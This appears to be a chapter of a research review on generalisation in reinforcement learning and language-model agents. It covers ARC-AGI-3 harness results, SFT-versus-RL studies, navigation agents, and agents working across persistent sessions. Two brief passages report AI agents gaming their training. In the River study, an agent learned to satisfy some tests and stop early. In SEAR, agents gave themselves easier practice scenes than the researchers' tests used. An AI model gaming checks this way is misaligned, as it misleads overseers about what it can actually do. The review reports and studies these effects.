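More reasoning made the tests cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so replied less often. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves.

ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapter, became the first model to score 100%. The table compares four models' scores with the adapter and with the Standard harness. For Claude Fable 5.2, the adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The table lists it under the adapter because it is well above the model's score with the Standard harness.

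| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness changes the order of the models as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, but both Astra models beat it with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models. The foundation is planning a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

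Not every recent model does well on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% on it, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles, in which the solver sees a few worked examples and has to give the answer for a new case. The solver has all the information from the start, as a supervised learner does, whereas an agent playing ARC-AGI-3's games has to act to obtain it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ARC-AGI-3 heavily penalises wasted actions, but the contrast suggests that skill at the static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games.

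### Memory as part of the agent

In the definition used for zero-shot generalisation, a policy maps the history of an episode to an action. A language model with fixed weights is only part of such a policy, because the harness determines how much of the history reaches the model. The same model in two harnesses therefore gives two different policies. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from two different agents built from GPT-6 Astra.

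The effect is in the direction we would expect from the epistemic POMDP. The rules of the game are hidden and the agent discovers them gradually through its moves, so an agent that loses some of what it has discovered has to discover it again. It may also repeat a failed experiment, like the classifier that keeps guessing "coat".

Astra's scores also fit this account, because switching to the adapter helped less at maximum effort than at medium. It added 59.8 percentage points at medium effort and 35.9 at maximum. A model that reasons for longer before each move may be better at reconstructing what it has lost, or it may write better notes. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

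They also don't measure the value of memory in general. Both harnesses give the agent some memory, and the adapter changes two things at once by keeping the reasoning and summarising the older conversation. A cleaner experiment would vary these separately and include an agent that sees only the current picture. The best evidence that full records help comes from the competition's prize for research papers. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won it with a method that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search this record with code.

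Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers can use the Standard harness to compare models that all have the same simple means of remembering. The adapter comes closer to showing what the model can do in practice, since users can turn on the same settings. Readers can't use a score for either purpose without knowing the harness, just as a Procgen score would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent had a memory.

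The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses, because people can build their own understanding of the games into them. Before the launch, it hired researchers to develop harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without one. The model could evidently perceive and control the games well enough, but the help built into the harnesses didn't carry over to every new game.

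That objection applies much less to the adapter, which contains no strategies for puzzle games. It preserves reasoning and summarises conversations in the same way for any task, and its high scores come from games that aren't public.

### How much the public games can show

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing models through their providers' online services, and 55 are for the competition. The foundation released a simple program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the recorded moves of human players. It does this without any understanding of the rules, much like a classifier that has memorised the mangoes it was trained on.

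For the same reason, the foundation excludes scores on public games from its official leaderboard. Developers report these scores themselves on a separate list, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. By the end of July 2026, one entry had reached 100%, another 99.9% for $654, and a third 99.0% for $400. These systems do more than replay moves. The 99.9% entry, for instance, makes the model check every proposed rule against its record of the game before it takes another action.

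*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of this kind. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it.

Part of that increase could come from how Zeng and colleagues ran the test. If a game's score was below 80, they ran it again with more reasoning effort or a stronger model and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results raises the average score even if the second setup is no better than the first. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. The public games are also easier than the others. Without the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored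 13.33% on them and 7.78% on the games for testing commercial models.

Random play is a weaker shortcut. In one public game, a random player finishes the first level once in 355 attempts. The foundation tolerates such luck on introductory levels and gives those levels little weight. Its acceptance limit for random play was one success in 10,000 attempts, and it also ran random players for a million steps to check that they never got past the later levels. Luck could have contributed to scores of half a per cent, but it can't explain scores above 90%.

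A subtler shortcut is to generate millions of similar puzzles and train the model on them. A new puzzle may then be so close to one from training that the model hardly has to adapt. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't say which colour each number stood for.

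The ARC Prize Foundation designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to have different mechanics from the public ones, so the test requires extrapolation from the public games. The foundation can't rule out that a developer has trained on similar games, and it acknowledges a small risk that the games it sends to providers' services will leak.

The competition avoids the risk of leaks through those services by requiring systems to run offline. Entrants may prepare for this type of game as much as they like, but the result depends on games they have never seen. ARC Prize (2026) describes an early entry by the winning team, Tufa Labs, in which a small open-source language model played by writing and running Python code. The team's final entry scored 72.56%. Preparing a system for a type of game can therefore help it with unseen games of that type, even though the first harnesses failed on some games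 their designers hadn't seen.

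## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The systems that do best on ARC-AGI-3 are built on language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train them further, usually in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word, so SFT is a form of behavioural cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards the ones that pass a test, such as whether the final number is correct.

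Several studies have found that models generalise better after reinforcement learning than after SFT. These studies compare two methods of training for the same problem, so their finding does not contradict the argument by Ghosh and colleagues that generalisation is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. That earlier argument compares two kinds of problem, one with a single prediction per case and one with a sequence of actions.

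Suppose a model has to repair a program by running commands and reading their output. It faces the same sequential problem, and lacks the same knowledge, whether it learned by copying an engineer or by earning a reward each time the program worked. Reinforcement learning could be the better training method and still leave a large generalisation gap.

### New rules for a card game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) started with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

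In the first task, GeneralPoints, the model sees four cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated which rule applied. For example, a king, a jack and two aces make 24 under the test rule (13 + 11 + 1 − 1), but the same sum gives 20 under the training rule.

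In the second task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It answered with compass directions in training and with relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance, using cards of the other colour and routes in cities other than New York, where the model had trained.

| Task and change | Start (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After more SFT (%) |
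|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, relative directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as pictures, relative directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as pictures, other colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets as pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The figures for relative directions are the share of individual steps that were correct, so they are higher than the share of completed routes would be.

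Reinforcement learning improved the model in all six tests, and further supervised fine-tuning made it worse than it had been at the start. But the improvement on puzzles with new card values was small, and the model still failed on 85% of them.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the initial SFT. Without it, every run on the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies and the checking program couldn't extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful. When Chu and colleagues started from a heavily fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

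### What supervised fine-tuning was missing

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the model learned to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", but had to use other symbols in the test, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

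Lin and colleagues then built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. Models that failed the real test did almost as well on the fake one as on their training task. They could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instruction, which had been identical in every training example. As in the mazes where the cheese is always in the same corner, the training data gave no reason to prefer the right rule ("use the symbols in the prompt") to the wrong one ("use these four words").

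The remedy was to vary the instruction, so that each Sokoban example used four random words for the directions and explained them in the prompt. Performance with unseen symbols rose markedly, and performance on the fake test collapsed.

Reinforcement learning held up better in the earlier study, even though its training rule was just as fixed, and part of the reason may be that it does less damage to what the model could already do. Lin and colleagues cite research finding that models stay closer to their original behaviour under reinforcement learning because they train on their own answers. In Lin and colleagues' own runs, the models followed new instructions well at the start of SFT but rapidly lost the ability. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original also helped, though less than varying the instructions.

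For harder puzzles, such as a larger grid with two boxes, the model needed both varied instructions and demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each answer. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two tasks. However, Lin and colleagues took the demonstrations from another model that they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so their method still uses reinforcement learning, though not to train the final model.

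Later work also focuses on the data. For models that handle pictures, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons often gave SFT less data. In its experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each mathematics question during reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary SFT used one.

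Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics with reinforcement learning raised its average score on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. The table shows how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) compared as the amount of training data increased.

| Data for SFT | Examples | Result on other kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | About 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
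| As many correct answers as reinforcement learning produced | 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| The same, plus wrong answers to match the total | 138,000 | About equal |
| The same total, from a mixture of two models | 138,000 | Better |

It is surprising that wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many contain correct steps before the mistake.

In the best mixture, 90% of the answers came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. The experiment therefore shows that copying can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, and even improve on it, but not that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning.

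Some of the difference between the methods may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the original model scored 9.2 and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7. The model fine-tuned on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10. A score of 1.1 suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to give its answer in the format the scoring program required.

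### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of more data to the variety of methods in the data. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often, and successfully, in subjects other than mathematics.

They support this with a theorem about a very simple network. Each training question has $K$ correct answers and contains a clue for each. One answer is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. Each test question contains only one of the clues, so only one answer is correct.

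- If the answers needed in the test each make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples for their question, SFT's error is of order $1/K^3$.
- If they each make up at most $1/K$, SFT succeeds at most half the time.
- Reinforcement learning has an error of order $1/K^3$ in both cases. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so the network learns them all equally.

With $K = 1{,}000$, the two thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%, and the theorem doesn't cover answers between them. The theorem also idealises reinforcement learning by assuming that it maximises the exact average reward over all possible answers. A real model learns only from the answers it writes. With eight attempts per question, it may never use a rare method, in which case training can't reinforce that method even if it works.

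### Learning from failed walks

Song compared PPO and behavioural cloning in Habitat, a navigation simulator, using agents with no pre-training. Both agents had a memory and trained in four indoor scenes, with 2,000 start-goal pairs per scene. The cloned agent learned from the shortest route for each pair, and the PPO agent learned from its own attempts.

Song measured how often the agents reached the goal and a stricter score, SPL, that also depends on route length. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes.

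On the training pairs, the cloned agent scored about 96% on both measures, and its SPL was 13% higher than PPO's. On new pairs in the same scenes, PPO reached the goal 96.75% of the time and did better than the cloned agent on both measures. It also did better in 14 scenes that neither agent had seen. Training the cloned agent on another 2,000 shortest routes per scene raised its SPL almost to PPO's, but it still reached the goal less often.

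According to Song, an agent that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the bedroom has learned a way to the bedroom. If two of its past routes cross, it can follow one to the crossing and then take the other, creating a route it has never taken before. The number of such combinations grows very quickly with experience.

This kind of recombination usually relies on value estimates that carry information from one attempt to another. In Song's formulas, however, PPO's training target is the reward the agent actually collected during the rest of an attempt. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the cloned agent never learned to recover from its errors. Its success rate and SPL were equal, so it took a shortest route whenever it reached the goal, while PPO often reached the goal by a detour.

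PPO also received more guidance than "trial and error" suggests. At every step in training, its reward included the change in its true walking distance to the goal, which the simulator computed from the map. When Song removed this part of the reward, PPO failed completely.

### Trying and revising within one answer

A language model that meets a new mathematics problem is in a similar position to the agent in the guessing game. The question determines the answer, but the model may not know which approach leads to it. If it commits to the most likely approach and is wrong, the rest of its answer is wasted. It may do better to try one approach, check the result and switch to another if it fails, all within one answer. Two papers from 2025 develop this idea.

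*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues that written solutions are poor material for learning how to find a solution. Its example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks about a line that turns around one point after another. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of over 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, while those who succeeded experimented with diagrams. The published solution includes neither the failed attempts nor the experiments.

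Xiang and colleagues write the process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $z_i$ are the thoughts that led to the solution, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $a$ are the written steps and the answer. A chain of thought, the name for reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, normally imitates only the written steps. Xiang and colleagues want models to produce the $z_i$ too, and call this a Meta Chain-of-Thought.

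A textbook author is like the players who could see the whole maze. Copying those players' direct routes worked less well than copying the blindfolded players' searches. Xiang and colleagues similarly propose fine-tuning a model on records of searches, including the dead ends, before using reinforcement learning. They also discuss meta-reinforcement learning as a way for models to discover new methods of reasoning.

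In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a training objective. They divide a model's reasoning into blocks and treat each block as an episode in which the model can learn something about the problem. Earlier blocks serve as training data for later ones.

Let $J_j$ be the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop after block $j$, and $J_j^*$ the highest probability that fine-tuning the same model could achieve with that many blocks. The regret over $k$ blocks is the total shortfall,

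$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(J_j^* - J_j\big)\right].$$

Suppose the best achievable probability of a correct answer is 0.9 after every block. A model whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has a total regret of 0.9, while one that stays at 0.1 for two blocks and then jumps to 0.9 has a total regret of 1.6. If only the final answer is rewarded, both models have the same expected reward because both end at 0.9.

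Qu and colleagues estimate $J_j$ by interrupting the reasoning and making the model give its best answer. Their method, MRT, adds a bonus for progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer:

$$\text{progress in block } j = J_j - J_{j-1}.$$

If the model succeeds after a pointless detour, the usual reward credits the detour along with everything else the model did. The progress bonus for the detour is zero, or negative if the detour made success less likely.

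In tests on mathematics with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, MRT raised accuracy over the starting model by two to three times as much as GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. MRT also used words about 1.5 times as efficiently as GRPO, and its regret remained lower when the model could write twice as much as in training.

Qu and colleagues, citing earlier work, argue that an agent must solve a meta-reinforcement-learning problem to generalise to new problems after a little interaction. But a mathematics problem has one right answer, which the model might have produced immediately with more training, so the model's uncertainty is closer to that in the epistemic POMDP. As in the guessing game, training does not encourage a model to learn to revise if it already gets every training problem right at the first attempt.

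GRPO partly avoids this difficulty through the way it scores answers. It compares a group of answers to the same question and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If all the answers are right, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time for a question that the model gets right 99% of the time, but only 0.4% of the time for one that it gets right half the time. Most of the training therefore comes from questions on which the model sometimes fails.

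### Checking without outside feedback

The analogy with the guessing game is weaker when a model reasons alone. In the game, the agent immediately loses a point for a wrong guess and so learns something it didn't know. A model that writes "wait, let me check" receives no new information from outside. Everything it works out next already followed from the question and what it learned in training.

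A language model can gain from pausing to revise an answer, as an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation would not, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people can see which two primes multiply to 8,633, but most can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. How much revising helps therefore depends on how well the model can recognise its own mistakes.

For example, suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of being right, and the model makes one fresh attempt if it rejects the first.

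| How the model checks its first answer | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Outside feedback, always correct | 84% |
| Its own check, correct 90% of the time | 79% |
| Its own check, which rejects 10% of answers whether right or wrong | 60% |

Even perfect feedback is useless if the second attempt repeats the first.

Qu and colleagues found that long reasoning often fails to bring this benefit. They examined a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and divided its reasoning into blocks, starting a new one wherever it wrote a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". On harder questions, stopping the model after fewer blocks, sampling several answers and taking the most common one was often better than letting it continue, for the same total computation. MRT is meant to correct this, but its progress bonus uses the right answers, which are available only in training,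 so the model still has to estimate its own progress at test time.

Chu and colleagues gave their model outside feedback on the card game. After each attempt, a program checked the answer, and the model received the result and all its earlier attempts before trying again. With the same amount of training computation, allowing one check per puzzle raised success under the new card values by 0.48 percentage points. Three checks raised it by 2.15, five by 2.99 and ten by 5.99. This fits the idea that models need to practise revising, but more checks also mean more attempts, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

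### Agents that repeat themselves

A language model acting as an agent gets plenty of feedback, because each action produces a response. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) examined how reinforcement learning carries over between environments such as text games and simulated household tasks. Agents that trained in one environment and then in a second did at least as well in the second as agents that trained only there, and mostly kept their skill in the first. But training sometimes made agents worse in environments they had not trained in. All three agents that trained first in TextCraft, a crafting game, and then elsewhere got worse at the household tasks in AlfWorld.

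*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines what generalises in terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. Yao and colleagues think that these agents get their separate skills, such as installing a package, mainly from pre-training and SFT. They think reinforcement learning then mostly changes how the agents combine these skills, for example whether they inspect their environment before acting or abandon an approach that isn't working.

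In records of its work on 589 tasks, an agent used much the same skills before and after reinforcement learning, and the pattern of which skills occurred together hardly changed (a correlation of 0.83). The pattern of which tasks drew on similar skills changed a great deal (a correlation of 0.27). Some of that change could be due to chance, and comparing two runs of the same agent would show how much.

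Habits also predicted success better than skills did. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a classifier using 12 features of the agent's behaviour ranked the solved one higher 74% of the time. A classifier using the list of skills did so about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Yao and colleagues' training recipe, River, has two main parts. The first is to remove bad training environments. More than 60% of the tasks in TMax, a public collection of about 15,000, had at least one flaw, such as a test that accepted wrong solutions. They kept about 3,500. The second is a small penalty for a turn in which both the command and the computer's response closely resemble those of an earlier turn.

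This penalty targets the same failure as in the guessing game, where the DQN kept guessing "coat". It has the same limitation as a list of failed guesses, because the designers supply the knowledge that repetition is useless. The rule is fairly flexible, though, since it does not penalise running a test again after a repair if the output changes substantially.

Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for verifying their work before finishing. The agents verified more often, but their scores didn't improve, even though verification had been one of the best predictors of success. Penalising repetition did improve scores, so the final recipe includes only that rule.

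River raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 12.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 19.4, compared with 17.8 for the best comparable open model. Across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the filtered tasks produced gains 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than training on all of TMax.

Yao and colleagues also tested transfer to new subjects by sorting the tasks into eight domains and training the agent on only some of them. Training on four domains worked as well as training on all eight. Training on only debugging and system administration gave a lower overall score, but one still well above that of SFT alone. The agent also improved in domains it had not trained on, such as data processing. The starting model had already seen many kinds of task in SFT, so this shows transfer of habits more than of knowledge.

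Better training scores didn't guarantee better benchmark results. In an early experiment with unfiltered tasks and rewards for partial solutions, an agent that started from narrow supervised fine-tuning improved in training and on similar tasks but got worse on the benchmarks. It had learned to satisfy some of the tests and stop early. Starting from more varied fine-tuning prevented the decline.

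### Sessions without resets

Most benchmarks give an agent a fresh start for every task, but people often use an agent for one job after another in the same session. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a study of this difference by Romain Froger and co-authors. They turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which conversations, files and earlier mistakes carry over. Agents that did well on single tasks were less reliable on these sequences. Froger and co-authors then trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole sequences, which made them more reliable and also helped on types of task not included in the training. Voss gives no figures for either effect.

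*CRONOS* (2026) reports a similar experiment with robots. It trained two models that turn pictures and instructions into movements, then had them carry out four tasks in a row. Models trained without resets between tasks did about as well on the first task as models trained in ordinary episodes. On the second task, in sequences seen during training, removing the resets raised one model's success rate from 26% to 40% and the other's from 18% to 33%. By the fourth task, it had nearly doubled one model's success rate and tripled the other's. The pattern was similar for new sequences.

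A long session gives an agent more experience to draw on. Karten, Zhang and Thomas, in *Prime Agent*, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that adapts as the agent works. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their files and notes from task to task with agents that started afresh. Keeping the files and notes helped most when time or computation was short, but experience also misled some agents, which applied an earlier lesson too broadly and searched only among options that suited the previous task.

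In the epistemic POMDP, the hidden environment stays the same throughout an episode, so what the agent learns early on remains true. In a session with many tasks, part of the environment changes with each task, and the agent has to work out which lessons still apply. An agent trained only on single tasks has never had to do this.

Without outside resets, an agent also influences where its next attempt starts. In *SEAR* (2026), language-model agents practised tasks on a real robot for up to 12 hours and had to rearrange the scene themselves after each attempt. Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row. Researchers then set up ten new scenes for each task. Only one of the six agents succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in four.

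The agents had practised on easier scenes than those the researchers had prepared. One task was to push a T-shaped block into position. Claude Opus 5 created 64 starting positions for itself, and only 10 of them required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the researchers' 10.
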